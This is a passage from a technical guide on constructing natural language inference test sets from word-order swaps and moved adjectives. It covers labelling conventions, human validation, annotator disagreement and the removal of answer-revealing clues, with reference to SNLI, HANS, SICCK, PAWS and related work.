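Whether an adjective preserves the entailment also depends on the noun. The workers accepted a "mock debate", which contains real arguments, as a debate, but they did not accept a "mock execution", in which nobody dies, as an execution. Ross, Davidson and Kim (2025), in *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?*, use human ratings of whether each of 798 adjective-noun combinations is still an instance of the noun. Most raters said that a counterfeit watch is still a watch, but they were divided on whether a "fake crowd" is a crowd. Even "homemade", which normally preserves the entailment, does not do so in "homemade cat".

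A builder therefore can't label privative and modal pairs by looking up the adjective's class. Excluding these adjectives is much easier, and the 60 on the list are a reasonable start. The exclusion matters little for captions, since people describing a photo rarely need words like "putative" or "erstwhile".

### When the noun or the context already supplies the adjective

Inserting a harmless adjective can still produce a wrong label if readers would have assumed the adjective anyway. Pavlick and Callison-Burch studied this in the data behind the Add-One task, 5,560 pairs made by inserting common adjectives into sentences from news, fiction, online debates and image captions. People were generally willing to infer "sandy beach" from "beach". They also assume that a thing worth mentioning is real and important, so they take problems to be "current" and "huge" and answers to be "correct".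 Whether the inference holds also depends on the noun. If someone has a baby, it is fine to say that they have a little baby, but if someone has control, it is wrong to say that they have little control.

The rest of the sentence can do the same. If an attack "killed at least 12 civilians", adding "deadly" to "attack" gives no new information, so the original sentence entails the modified one.

Pavlick and Callison-Burch found that the great majority of adjectives in image captions, the source of SNLI's premises, narrow the noun down. Adjectives that don't were more common in the other genres they studied. In online debates, 36% of the combinations meant the same with and without the adjective. MNLI covers more varied genres, so modifier pairs built from it would probably need more checking.

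The cat example has this problem. Dry grass is usually yellow, so a reader who learns that a yellow cat is sitting in dry grass might well conclude that the grass is yellow. Neutral is still the logically correct label, but SNLI's labels record what ordinary readers infer. Reversing the pair fixes this, because yellow grass is no reason to expect a yellow cat. Step 3 of the procedure doesn't catch such cases and may make them more common, because an adjective that captions often use with a noun may describe something typical of it. Human readers chose neutral for 88% of the pairs in a sample of the modifier set, a check described in the next section.

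Existing data on typical properties could serve as a filter. Apidianaki and Garí Soler describe a collection in which three native speakers decided whether no, few, some, most or all members of a category have a given property. They answered "all" for healthy bananas, while for red apples one answered "most" and two answered "some". A builder could drop every hypothesis that adds an adjective marked "all" or "most" to its noun. But the collection covers only about 540 concepts, and BERT is not a good substitute. When fine-tuned to decide whether an adjective is typical of a noun, it was right about 70% of the time on a set where guessing would be right about half the time.

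The context can also rule out an adjective. "A man with an empty bag is drinking from a glass" is fine, but "A man with a bag is drinking from an empty glass" is not, because drinking from a glass normally implies that there is something in it.

It helps to start from captions in which neither noun originally had the adjective. In a pilot study, Pavlick and Callison-Burch compared sentences whose writers had used the adjective with sentences whose writers had not. Deleting and reinserting the adjective in the first group led to far more judgements of entailment, because writers tend to leave other hints. A sentence about "investor confidence in the U.S. financial system" is plainly about the financial system even without the word "financial". This may also explain some of the 27% of ordinary additions that workers did not label neutral in the newspaper study, where every sentence had originally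 contained the adjective.

### Other words that change the label

Quantifiers and negation can reverse the usual labels for deleting and adding modifiers. "There is a brown dog" implies "There is a dog", but not the reverse. With "no", the shorter sentence implies the longer one, so "There is no dog" implies "There is no brown dog", but not the reverse. *NeuralLog* (2021) describes a system that combines neural networks with logical rules and handles this by marking each position in a sentence as upward or downward. Deleting a modifier is valid in upward positions, and inserting one is valid in downward positions.

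For moves, "no" is harmless. If neither of two sentences implies the other, then neither of their negations does. "Every" is more dangerous, because its noun is in a downward position while the rest of the sentence is in an upward one:

- Premise: Every boy is wearing a small hat.
- Hypothesis: Every small boy is wearing a hat.

"Every boy wore a small hat" entails "Every small boy wore a hat", because adding "small" to "boy" and removing it from "hat" both weaken the claim. The reverse inference is neutral. A builder should filter out sentences with "every", "each" and "all", or label such pairs by hand.

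Two nouns may also refer to the same thing, in which case moving a modifier from one to the other changes the meaning little or not at all. "The Belgian man is a doctor" and "The man is a Belgian doctor" are equivalent, and "a happy group of people" is hardly different from "a group of happy people". A program should therefore skip pairs of nouns linked by "of" or "is". The "of" case is likely to come up often, since "a group of people" is an obvious way to begin a caption.

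### SICCK: quantifiers, negation and adjectives together

Akoju, Vacareanu and colleagues (2023) deliberately insert such words rather than filter them out in *Synthetic Dataset for Evaluating Complex Compositional Knowledge for Natural Language Inference*. Their dataset, SICCK, has 1,304 pairs, all derived from 15 pairs in SICK, a 2014 inference dataset. One of the 15 is already a subject-object swap ("The turtle is following the fish" and "The fish is following the turtle"). Another moves the adjective "black", among other changes, turning a girl with a black bag on a crowded train into "a cramped black train" on a girl's bag.

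A program parses each sentence to find the subject, verb and object, then attaches a modifier to one or sometimes two of them. The modifiers are universal quantifiers such as "every", existential ones such as "some" and "exactly one", negations such as "not every", and a few adjectives and adverbs, including "green", "happy" and "elegantly". The program modifies the premise, the hypothesis or both. Insertion adds words, so the vocabulary generally changes unless both sentences receive the same modifier.

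Annotators labeled the sentence pairs by hand, using seven relations from natural logic, a system for reasoning directly on sentences. They compared the sets of situations that the two sentences describe. The label is forward entailment if the premise's set lies inside the hypothesis's set, and reverse entailment if the hypothesis's set lies inside the premise's. For example, "An old man is sitting in a field" entails "A man is sitting in a field", but changing the hypothesis to "Every man is sitting in a field" changes the label to reverse entailment. The other relations are equivalence, two kinds of mutual exclusion (negation and alternation), cover (the two sets overlap and together include everything), and independence (which corresponds to neutral).

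Labeling the pairs was hard even with written guidelines. The five annotators' first-round agreement had a kappa below 0.4, and they revised the labels until each group converged. They still hadn't agreed on whether 260 pairs were negation or alternation, though both count as contradiction in ordinary inference. The paper gives the number of neutral pairs as 393 in one place and 593 in another, and the larger figure fits the total much better.

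Akoju and colleagues then tested three existing models. They reduced the seven relations to four labels, and whenever a model answered "neutral" they ran the pair backwards to see whether it was a reverse entailment. The Decomposable Attention Model, here with more modern word vectors, got 20% right overall. The two pretrained models did better, but their accuracy depended heavily on the kind of modifier:

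| Modifier | Pairs | DeBERTa | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives and adverbs | 602 | 77% | 71% |
| Universal quantifiers | 217 | 66% | 68% |
| Existential quantifiers | 303 | 61% | 59% |
| Negation | 167 | 31% | 35% |
| All pairs | 1,304 | 66% | 63% |

Adjectives and adverbs were the easiest group, and logical words caused most of the difficulty. Many of the negated pairs were neutral, but the models often gave them another label. Both models also did worse with modifiers on the verb than with modifiers on the object.

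Fine-tuning on SICCK gave mixed results. RoBERTa's accuracy ranged from 60% to 79% depending on the training settings, while DeBERTa's fell to between 37% and 42%. These results are weaker evidence than they seem for Akoju and colleagues' conclusion that the models learned little about how modifiers combine with the rest of a sentence. DeBERTa's drop of more than 20 points suggests that something went wrong in its training, and RoBERTa's best result was a gain of 16 points. But that gain is also hard to interpret, because all the pairs come from 15 originals. Unless every variant of an original stays on the same side of the train-test split, a model can do well on the test pairs by remembering similar pairs from training.

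## Choosing the gold label and checking it with people

A swapping program can guarantee that two sentences contain the same words, but not how their meanings are related. Shorten the sled pair to "A woman is pulling a child" and "A child is pulling a woman". In logic, the premise is

$$\exists x\,\exists y\,[\mathrm{woman}(x) \wedge \mathrm{child}(y) \wedge \mathrm{pull}(x,y)]$$

and the hypothesis is

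$$\exists x\,\exists y\,[\mathrm{woman}(x) \wedge \mathrm{child}(y) \wedge \mathrm{pull}(y,x)]$$

The premise and hypothesis can both be true, for instance if there are two women and two children. The hypothesis can also be false while the premise is true, so under strict logic the pair is neutral. But most readers probably picture one woman, one child and one act of pulling. On that reading the hypothesis is false if the premise is true, so the pair is a contradiction.

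Moving an adjective causes less trouble. The yellow cat pair stays neutral even if both sentences describe the same scene, because the grass may or may not be yellow.

### The same-event convention

Bowman and colleagues faced this problem when they designed SNLI. They give the example of "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" paired with "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean". The sentences contradict each other if they report the same sinking, but the pair is neutral if there may have been two boats.

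A dataset has to either assume that both sentences describe the same event or not, and each choice causes problems. Without the assumption, very few sentences contradict each other, because only sweeping claims such as "No boat has ever sunk" are incompatible with other sentences. If the dataset does make the assumption, unrelated sentences become contradictions. "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" would contradict "I had a sandwich for lunch today", since no single event is both.

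SNLI adopts the assumption and mostly avoids the sandwich problem by having workers write about one photo. A worker who reads "A dog is lying in the grass" can assume it is the only dog and write a contradiction about the same dog. Bowman and colleagues considered the problem greatly reduced, though not solved.

Williams and colleagues doubted that the same approach would work for MNLI, because government reports are much more abstract than captions and untrained workers might not follow explicit rules about what refers to what. After some trial runs, they settled on prompts asking for sentences that are definitely correct, possibly correct or definitely incorrect about "the situation or event in the line". To their surprise, all five workers' labels matched on 58.2% of the pairs, almost the same as SNLI's 58.3%.

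A model trained on either dataset has therefore learned its labels under the same-event convention, which is a good reason to use the convention in a test set too. However, the convention doesn't determine the label for every swap, because one photo can show more than one action. "A boy is looking at a girl" and "A girl is looking at a boy" are both true of a photo of the two looking at each other. Under SNLI's instructions, a contradiction must be definitely false of the photo, so this swap doesn't qualify as one.

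### What a swap does to different verbs

A relation $R$ is symmetric if $R(x,y)$ always implies $R(y,x)$, and asymmetric if $R(x,y)$ always rules out $R(y,x)$. Most verbs are neither, and the gold label for their subject-object swaps depends on the labeling convention.

| Relation | Premise (the hypothesis is its swap) | Label under strict logic | Label if both describe one photo |
|---|---|---|---|
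| Symmetric | The buyer met the seller | entailment | entailment |
| Asymmetric | The man is taller than the woman | contradiction | contradiction |
| Neither, and normally one-way at any moment | The woman is pulling the child | neutral | contradiction |
| Neither, and can go both ways at once | The boy is looking at the girl | neutral | neutral |

The table assumes that "the man" and "the woman" are the same people in both sentences. If the sentences use "a" instead of "the", even "taller than" needs a labeling convention, because a man can be taller than one woman and shorter than another. Captions mostly use "a", while the HANS templates use "the". So in HANS it is mostly clear who the participants are, but not whether the two sentences describe the same event.

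A builder can start from the verbs in *Inferring symmetry in natural language* (Tanchip, Yu and colleagues, 2020), which lists 20 symmetric verbs, including "marry", "resemble" and "meet", and 20 that it calls asymmetric, including "love", "hit" and "chase". Here "asymmetric" only means "not symmetric". Two people can love each other, so a builder who labels the whole second list "contradiction" will get some pairs wrong.

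Symmetric verbs can cause labelling problems too. Tanchip and colleagues took ten sentences for each verb from web text and had seven people rate how similar each sentence was in meaning to its reversal. They used several sentences per verb because earlier psychology experiments had shown that judgements depend on who or what the sentence names as well as on the verb. People treated "John met Mark" as symmetric but "My sister met Meryl Streep" as asymmetric, presumably because the reversed sentence makes the film star sound like the lucky one. The reversal changes the emphasis but is still true. Similarity ratings therefore can't replace inference labels. They don't separate neutral from contradiction, and they can make an entailment look like a non-entailment.

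The filters for reciprocal verbs described earlier remove many of the symmetric cases, but the test sets' builders disagree about which verbs count as reciprocal. Kim and colleagues filtered out "kiss" as reciprocal, while Tanchip and colleagues use "Gab kissed Anna" as an example of a sentence that does not imply its reversal.

### Contradiction, neutral or "non-entailment"

The builders of the main test and training sets chose three different labels for what is essentially the same operation.

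Nie and colleagues labelled their swaps contradiction, on the grounds that the participants' roles are reversed. This fits SNLI, the source of their captions.

Min and colleagues assumed that inverting a sentence makes the pair neutral, reasoning that "the detective followed the suspect" and "the suspect followed the detective" refer to different events. If so, neutral is correct, but MNLI's workers wrote each hypothesis about the situation described in its premise, so contradiction would arguably have matched the rest of the training data better. The choice didn't affect their main results, because they tested on HANS, which doesn't distinguish neutral from contradiction. On the swap set, however, a model that had learned their label perfectly would score zero.

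McCoy and colleagues merged contradiction and neutral into "non-entailment" because they often couldn't tell which label was right. One of their examples pairs the premise "The actor was helped by the judge" with the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge". The pair could be neutral, since the actor may have helped the judge too. But the premise suggests that the help went one way, so the pair could count as a contradiction by the looser standard of crowdsourced data.

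A three-label model can still be scored on a two-label test. McCoy and colleagues took the model's most probable label and counted either contradiction or neutral as non-entailment. Another method is to add the probabilities of those two labels and compare the sum with the probability of entailment. The methods can disagree. With probabilities of 0.40 for entailment, 0.35 for contradiction and 0.25 for neutral, the first gives entailment and the second gives non-entailment, by 0.60 to 0.40. They must agree when one label has more than half the probability, which was almost always the case for the models McCoy and colleagues tested.

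Merging "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label means the answer key no longer depends on assuming that both sentences describe the same event. It also keeps the distinction that matters most for these tests, since a model that ignores word order fails by answering "entailment". However, the score no longer separates "neutral" answers from "contradiction" answers. A model that answers "contradiction" whenever it sees rearranged words would get full marks on both swaps and moved adjectives, although "contradiction" is wrong for the moved adjectives.

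Merging also raises the score a model can get by guessing. A model that picks one of the three labels at random scores 33% on swaps with a three-label key, but 67% with a merged one. HANS offsets this by including equally many entailment pairs, on which the same model scores 33%, so its average is 50%. A set made up only of swaps lacks these pairs, so the model's score stays at 67%.

### What people answered

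Nie and colleagues checked their labels with human readers, using 100 pairs from each set.

| Set | Intended label | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap set | contradiction | 2% | 84% | 14% |
| Modifier set | neutral | 10% | 2% | 88% |

On the swaps, nearly all of the readers' disagreements with the gold labels were between contradiction and neutral, as one would expect if some readers allowed for a second event or for an action going both ways. Merging those two labels raises agreement from 84% to 98%. On the modifier set, most disagreements were between neutral and entailment, so the same merge raises agreement only from 88% to 90%.

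*Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) suggests an explanation for the modifier result. It examined several hundred MNLI pairs, most of them with 100 crowd labels each, and found that many annotators accepted hypotheses that added a small detail to otherwise entailed content. Of 100 annotators, 97 accepted an added "said the report", 32 accepted "American" inserted before "history", and only 7 accepted "all year round". The less central the detail was to the sentence's main point, the easier it seemed to overlook. A moved adjective is this kind of detail, so some of the 10% who answered "entailment" may have missed it. Others may have correctly inferred it, as with yellow grass.

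One hundred pairs is a small sample. For a share $\hat p$ of $n$ answers, the Wilson interval, a standard 95% confidence interval for proportions, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

With $\hat p = 0.84$ and $n = 100$, this gives $0.827 \pm 0.072$, or about 76% to 90%. The corresponding interval for the modifier set's 88% is about 80% to 93%.

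These figures give a rough ceiling on accuracy. A model that interpreted every swap as these people did would score about 84%, though the true figure could be anywhere from 76% to 90%. A model that scores 97% does not necessarily interpret the sentences better than one that scores 88%. It may have learned that the gold label for a swap is always "contradiction", which is easy to pick up from training on similar pairs.

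The ceiling is approximate because some of the 16 deviating answers may be the readers' mistakes rather than errors in the gold labels. In SNLI, individual workers matched the gold label 89% of the time, which is within the interval for the swap set, so the check doesn't show that the swap labels are worse than SNLI's. Nie and colleagues claimed only that most of the labels are correct, and they intended the sets to expose a weakness rather than serve as general benchmarks.

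McCoy and colleagues ran a much larger check on HANS. They divided it into 114 categories, drew 20 pairs from each, and collected five judgements per pair from workers on Mechanical Turk. Each worker also answered ten easy controls, five pairing a sentence with itself and five pairing a sentence with its negation. The researchers excluded anyone who got a control wrong, which removed 105 of the 200 participants and left an average of between two and three judgements per pair.

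The remaining workers answered 76% of the pairs correctly, whereas workers from the same marketplace had scored 92% on MNLI. Three linguists who didn't know the project, each labelling one pair per category, reached 97%. The labels are evidently right by a trained reader's standard, but HANS is hard for people who spend nine seconds on a pair. The 76% averages over all thirty HANS templates, so it is not a ceiling for swaps. Some templates use sentences known to mislead readers, such as "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived", which seems at first to say that the actors presented the doctors.

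The workers were also about equally accurate on entailment pairs (75%) and non-entailment pairs (77%). If they had relied on the word-overlap heuristic, they would have done well on the first and badly on the second, as the models did. Overlap does sometimes mislead people, but Jiang and de Marneffe found only eight such pairs, so this is a minor qualification. In one, a statement "sounds convincing" when some townsfolk say it, and 68 of 100 annotators accepted that the townsfolk *think* it sounds convincing.

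### A labelling protocol

The following procedure combines what worked in these checks with recent research on annotator disagreement. The particular thresholds are a matter of judgement.

Whoever builds the test set should choose the convention before anyone labels anything, and tell the annotators. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) includes its full guidelines, which are short and easy to reuse. Their one-line definitions of the three labels leave open whether the two sentences describe the same scene, so a swap set needs one more sentence, such as "Assume that both sentences describe the same photo." Worked examples with "pull" and "look at" would show what this assumption does and doesn't settle.

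Five annotators per pair is a reasonable number. If each person independently chooses the right label 85% of the time, a majority vote is right 94% of the time with three annotators and 97% with five. At nine seconds per judgement, five people can label all 971 swaps and 1,783 modifier pairs in about 34 hours of combined work, so there is little reason to check only a sample of 100.

Adding annotators helps only with annotation errors. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) separates these errors, such as carelessness or misread instructions, from real differences in interpretation, which checking should not remove. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, cites earlier work showing that disagreement about inference persists as annotators are added. Choi also tried to predict disagreement from the sentences, using 3,113 pairs with 100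 labels each, but negation, quantifiers and related features explained only a few percent of the variation. Someone building a test set therefore probably can't use a list of such words to find the pairs people will disagree on.

HANS-style controls can screen out annotators who aren't reading. Annotators can pass them without understanding the convention, so the test should also include a few pairs like the boats, whose label depends on it. Williams and colleagues did something similar for MNLI, labelling one percent of the validation pairs themselves and paying workers a dollar for each matching label.

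Asking annotators for a one-sentence explanation, on at least some pairs, helps show whether they applied the convention. A reader who answers "neutral" because "they could be looking at each other" has applied it, but one whose reason is "there may be another child" hasn't. Annotators who agree on a label can differ in the same way. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) describes two annotators who both chose contradiction, although only one of them assumed that the sentences were about the same season. Confidence ratings are less useful here. Riedler and colleagues' annotators gave an average confidence of 4.7 out of 6 on pairs where they split three to two, not far below the 5.4 for unanimous pairs.

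**Which pairs to keep.** Jiang and de Marneffe treat 80 votes out of 100 as agreement on a single label, which corresponds to four out of five:

| Votes | What to do with the pair |
|---|---|
| At least four for the intended label | Keep it and score it with three labels |
| At least four for contradiction and neutral together, but fewer than four for the intended label | Score it only as non-entailment |
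| Two or more for entailment | Leave it out of the score |

The last row catches missed symmetric verbs and adjectives that readers already assume. It may remove a fair number of modifier pairs, since people often disagree about neutral labels. Riedler and colleagues had five people relabel 225 SNLI pairs whose gold label was neutral. All five chose the same label for only 105, and the majority chose entailment for 31. The researchers had selected the pairs for a study of how labels change when a photo replaces the caption, so the rates for SNLI as a whole may differ.

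Dropping disputed pairs leaves a set of clear cases, and the votes used to select them will agree with the gold labels. A fair human score therefore has to come from people who did not vote on the pairs.

**Reporting.** Publish the votes for every pair, including the dropped ones, with an anonymous code for each annotator. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) shows that annotators differ in how often they use each label, so a surplus of "neutral" may come from one cautious person. To summarise disagreement on a pair, Choi uses the gap between the two largest vote shares and the entropy

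$$H = -\sum_{y} p_y \log_2 p_y$$

where $p_y$ is the share of votes for label $y$. Entropy is 0 for a unanimous vote, 0.72 for four to one and 0.97 for three to two. But it is the same whether the one dissenter answered "neutral" or "entailment". On a swap, the first is usually a disagreement about the convention, whereas the second may mean that the label is wrong, so the raw counts should appear next to any summary.

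## Removing clues that give the answer away

A pair can be a poor test even if its sentences have matching words and five readers agree on its label, because a model may predict the label without comparing the sentences. The hypothesis may be so odd that a reader could reject it without seeing the premise, or every pair in the set may have the same label, so a model that always gives that label is always right.

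### Hypotheses that are absurd on their own

Kim and colleagues explained that their passive reversals can give the answer away without the premise. Their example was "A man is being worn by a hat", which is false regardless of the premise. To measure the problem, they trained a hypothesis-only classifier, which never sees the premise, on SNLI together with their ordinary passives and passive reversals. It correctly labelled 95.98% of the passive reversals (693 of 722), compared with 67.89% of SNLI's original hypotheses and 64.69% of the ordinary passives.

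If the classifier had learned that all passive sentences are contradictions, it would be right on every passive reversal but on only about a third of ordinary passives, which keep the label of the sentence they came from. The classifier could evidently tell reversed passives from ordinary ones, although both contain the same words, and the obvious difference is that the ordinary ones make sense.

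An order-blind model can't use the absurdity of a swapped sentence as a clue, because it can't distinguish "a man wearing a hat" from "a hat wearing a man". A model that processes word order and has learned what usually wears what can use this clue to pass a test full of absurd swaps without checking who does what in the premise.

The swaps of people's names did much better in the same check. After training on FEVER with these swaps added, the classifier got only 15.94% of them right (11 of 69). Nothing in "Lola Lane's name was taken from Lois Lane's name" shows that the names are the wrong way round. However, the gap of 80 points probably overstates the improvement. In the FEVER training data, 92% of pairs are neutral and 2% are contradictions, so a classifier with no clues will tend to answer "neutral", which is wrong for every swap. A fairer test would give the classifier each claim in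 both orders and count how often its answer changes. A newer model might also have another clue, because the claims are about real people and characters and its training text may show which order is true.

In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) measured how much the order of subject and object alone reveals. They compared the probability that each of five language models, from BERT to a model with 30 billion parameters, gave to a sentence before and after its subject and object were swapped.

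| Participants | Example | How often the models preferred the sensible order |
|---|---|---|
| A person and a thing | The teacher bought the laptop | 93–98% of pairs |
| Two people, one order likelier | The nanny tutored the boy | 74–84% of pairs |
| Two people, both orders likely | The cheerleader kissed the quarterback | both orders scored about the same |

Restricting swaps to people therefore helps but isn't enough. Larger models did better on sentences like the nanny's, so current models can presumably exploit such clues more. A sentence is safe only if either person could equally well do the action. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) illustrates this with "the chef was pushed by the painter", where only grammar shows who acts, unlike "the ball was kicked by the boy", where common sense is enough.

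Several published tests of models that match images to text had this flaw. The models had to choose between a true caption and a false one, and many of the false captions came from rules that swap or replace words, which produced sentences like "The grass is eating the horse." In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) scored the captions with a plausibility scorer and a grammar checker, neither of which saw the images. On nine of ten tasks, picking the caption with the better score beat the best image-text models.

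They also found that the flaw inflated the apparent benefit of training. An image model fine-tuned on rule-made swaps scored 94% on swaps of the same kind, compared with 69% for a model fine-tuned without them. On more natural swaps, the scores were 76% and 71%. Most of the 25-point gain apparently came from learning to spot bad sentences.

### Keeping both orders plausible

HANS avoids absurd hypotheses through its vocabulary. McCoy and colleagues started from a word list in which every noun is a plausible subject of every verb and a plausible object of every transitive verb. When a template needed more words, they checked the additions by hand. A program can then combine any two nouns with any verb without producing sentences such as "The book read the student."

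Two plausible sentences can still differ in likelihood. Lawyers probably advise actors more often than actors advise lawyers, for example. But if the program draws the nouns at random, the likelier order will be the premise about as often as the hypothesis, so it won't help a model predict the label. The drawback is that the test set covers a narrow range of situations, with doctors, lawyers and senators repeatedly seeing and advising one another.

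*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) kept the variety of real text and used a language model and human readers to remove bad sentences. It tests paraphrase identification, which means deciding whether two sentences have the same meaning, but its method also applies to inference. A typical pair is "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York".

Their program first tags each word with its part of speech and each name as a person, place or organisation. The sequence of tags becomes a template, which the program refills from left to right with the sentence's own words, using each word once. In the flights example, either name can go into either place slot. A language model scores the unfinished sentences as they grow, and the program keeps the 100 best at each step. If $s$ is the original sentence and $s'$ the best rearrangement, the program accepts the pair when

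$$LM(s') \geq LM(s) - 3$$

where $LM$ is the logarithm of the probability that the language model assigns. With natural logarithms, this means that the new sentence may be at most about twenty times less probable than the old one. The filter is severe, and only about 3% of candidates got through.

Annotators then read each new sentence without seeing its source and accepted, corrected or rejected it. They kept about 88% of the sentences, some after small corrections such as changing "a apple" to "an apple". Five people judged whether each remaining pair had the same meaning, and Zhang and colleagues kept only pairs on which at least four agreed.

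Most swaps change the meaning. Of the swapped pairs, 67% of those from Quora, a question-and-answer site, and 88% of those from Wikipedia were non-paraphrases. To balance the Wikipedia part, Zhang and colleagues added sentences that a program had translated into German and back, which nearly always preserved the meaning. If only the paraphrases had contained translated sentences, a model could have learned to recognise machine translation instead of comparing meanings. To prevent this, they also paired the translations with the swapped sentences. If a swapped sentence $s'$ differs in meaning from the original $s$, and a translation $t$ means the same as $s$, then $s'$ and $t$ also differ in meaning.

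The finished collection has 108,463 pairs. Zhang and colleagues trained several models on ordinary Quora question pairs, then trained them again with about 12,000 PAWS pairs added, and tested both versions on PAWS pairs from Quora:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words (here including pairs of neighbouring words) | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| Decomposable Attention Model | 33.3% | 67.4% |
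| ESIM | 38.9% | 66.5% |
| BERT | 33.5% | 85.0% |

BERT scored 90.5% on ordinary Quora questions both times, so the improvement did not lower its accuracy there. In PAWS, 31.3% of the Quora pairs are paraphrases, so a program that always answers "paraphrase" would score about 31%, and one that always answers "not a paraphrase" would score about 69%. The Decomposable Attention Model doubled its score but still ended slightly below the second program. It ignores word order, so it probably did little more than change its usual answer. BERT's 85% is well above what either program would score.

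The Wikipedia pairs are better balanced, and always answering "not a paraphrase" would score about 56% on them. The bag-of-words model, trained on those pairs, scored 55.8% and the Decomposable Attention Model 57.1%, while BERT reached 90.4%. These scores alone show which models learned to use word order.

### Sets with one correct answer

Every label in the swap set is "contradiction" and every label in the modifier set is "neutral", so a program can score 100% on either set by always printing that set's label, without reading the sentences. Combining the two sets only partly fixes this, because the modifier set is nearly twice as large and always printing "neutral" would still be right for 65% of the pairs.

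The sets are still useful despite these perfect scores. Training only on SNLI wouldn't teach a model to answer "contradiction" whenever the words match, so its wrong answers on the swap set are real failures. Only a high score is ambiguous, because the model may have learned the fixed answer.

The Comparisons dataset of Dasgupta and colleagues deals with such clues by giving each premise two hypotheses that contain the same words but have opposite labels. For the premise "The woman is more cheerful than the man", one such pair is "The man is less cheerful than the woman", which follows from the premise, and "The woman is less cheerful than the man", which contradicts it. The dataset has three types of sentence pair, with 14,670 pairs of each. In the table, the premise is always "X is more Y than Z".

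| Type | Contradicted hypothesis | Entailed hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Z is more Y than X | X is more Y than Z |
| More/less | X is less Y than Z | Z is less Y than X |
| Not | X is not more Y than Z | Z is not more Y than X |

Comparisons also avoid most of the labelling trouble described in the previous section, because "more cheerful than" is asymmetric, like "taller than".

**Why an order-blind model cannot exceed 50%.** Take a premise $p$ with its entailed hypothesis $h_E$ and its contradicted hypothesis $h_C$. In every row of the table, the two hypotheses contain the same words equally often, so $S_{h_E} = S_{h_C}$. An order-blind model therefore computes

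$$g(S_p, S_{h_E}) = g(S_p, S_{h_C})$$

and gives both hypotheses the same label $\hat y$. The number of correct answers for this premise is

$$\mathbf{1}[\hat y = \text{entailment}] + \mathbf{1}[\hat y = \text{contradiction}] \leq 1$$

since $\hat y$ can't be both. With $n$ premises there are $2n$ sentence pairs, of which the model gets at most $n$ right, or 50%. Guessing doesn't help either. If the model answers "entailment" with probability $q_E$ and "contradiction" with probability $q_C$, it expects $q_E + q_C$ correct answers per premise, which is again at most 1.

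The proof also gives the exact score. An order-blind model gets one of the two right unless it answers "neutral", in which case it gets both wrong. If it answers "neutral" for a share $\nu$ of the premises, its accuracy is

$$\frac{1 - \nu}{2}$$

Dasgupta and colleagues tested two models trained only on SNLI. The sentence encoder InferSent, which reads the words in order, scored 84.84% on SNLI's test set. An order-blind baseline, which averages the word vectors of each sentence and passes the two averages to a classifier, scored 53.99% on SNLI.

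| Type | InferSent | Word average |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 50.37% | 50.0% |
| More/less | 50.35% | 30.24% |
| Not | 45.24% | 48.98% |

On the more/less type, InferSent beats the word average by 20 points, but a model could gain those points without using word order, just by never answering "neutral". By the formula above, the word average scored 30.24% because it answered "neutral" about 40% of the time. *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues, 2019), a longer version of the study, warns against this comparison. The right baseline is the best possible order-blind model, which could reach 50%, and InferSent hardly exceeds that on any type. It labelled nearly all the "same" pairs entailment and nearly all the "more/less" pairs contradiction, so it got about half of each type right.

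InferSent scored 45.24% on the "not" type, below the 50% that a model would have scored if it ignored word order and never answered "neutral". It labeled true contradictions "entailment" more often than it gave that label to true entailments. In this type, the contradicted hypothesis keeps X and Z in the premise's order, while the entailed one swaps them. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that InferSent had learned a weak rule that a changed order counts against entailment. This rule is right for the "same" type and wrong for the other two.

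A test set made of swaps and repeated sentences would not catch a model that relies on noun order. If the model answers "entailment" when the nouns are in the same order and "contradiction" when they are not, it scores 100% without knowing how any verb relates to its subject. On the Comparisons dataset, the same model scores 100% on the "same" type and 0% on the other two. A good set of control pairs therefore needs entailments in which the noun order changes and contradictions in which it doesn't.

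Passives can supply them for ordinary verbs. Kim and colleagues paired each reversal with an ordinary passive of the same words, but the reversals could still be absurd, and their premises stayed the same. Swapping the premise too gives four pairs:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The woman is pulling the child | The child is being pulled by the woman | entailment |
| The woman is pulling the child | The woman is being pulled by the child | contradiction |
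| The child is pulling the woman | The child is being pulled by the woman | contradiction |
| The child is pulling the woman | The woman is being pulled by the child | entailment |

Each premise and each hypothesis now occurs once with each label, so a classifier given only one of the two sentences can't get more than two of the four pairs right. A model that ignores word order has the same limit, because it must give all four pairs the same answer. The rule about noun order also fails, because the entailments here are the pairs in which the nouns change order. A model could still learn the reverse of that rule, so a set should also include active hypotheses.

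With this design, even absurd sentences don't give the answer away. "The hat is wearing the man" is nonsense, but it entails "The man is being worn by the hat", so the absurd hypothesis is an entailment as often as a contradiction. Such sentences are still better left out, because a model or a person may reject them for reasons unrelated to grammar.

### A checklist before publishing a set

1. **Count the labels for every visible feature.** Repeated sentences, changed noun order, passive verbs and the word "not" should each occur about equally often with each label. Where one doesn't, add control pairs until it does. Publish the score of the best fixed answer next to the models' scores, since the PAWS results are easy to misread without it.

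2. **Run a hypothesis-only test.** Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the procedure: choose the part of the input to keep, cut all training and test examples down to it, train a new model from scratch, and test it. In a set of swaps, all pairs made from one source sentence should go into the same half, or the classifier can remember them.

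Testing for these clues by removing the premise requires a model trained on the dataset. *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference dataset about Southeast Asian culture, reports that two language models scored only 21–29% on F1 (which combines precision and recall) without the premise, against 77–88% with it. These were apparently ready-made models that had not been trained on the dataset, so they had no chance to learn its particular clues. Their low scores without the premise are therefore only weak evidence that it has none.

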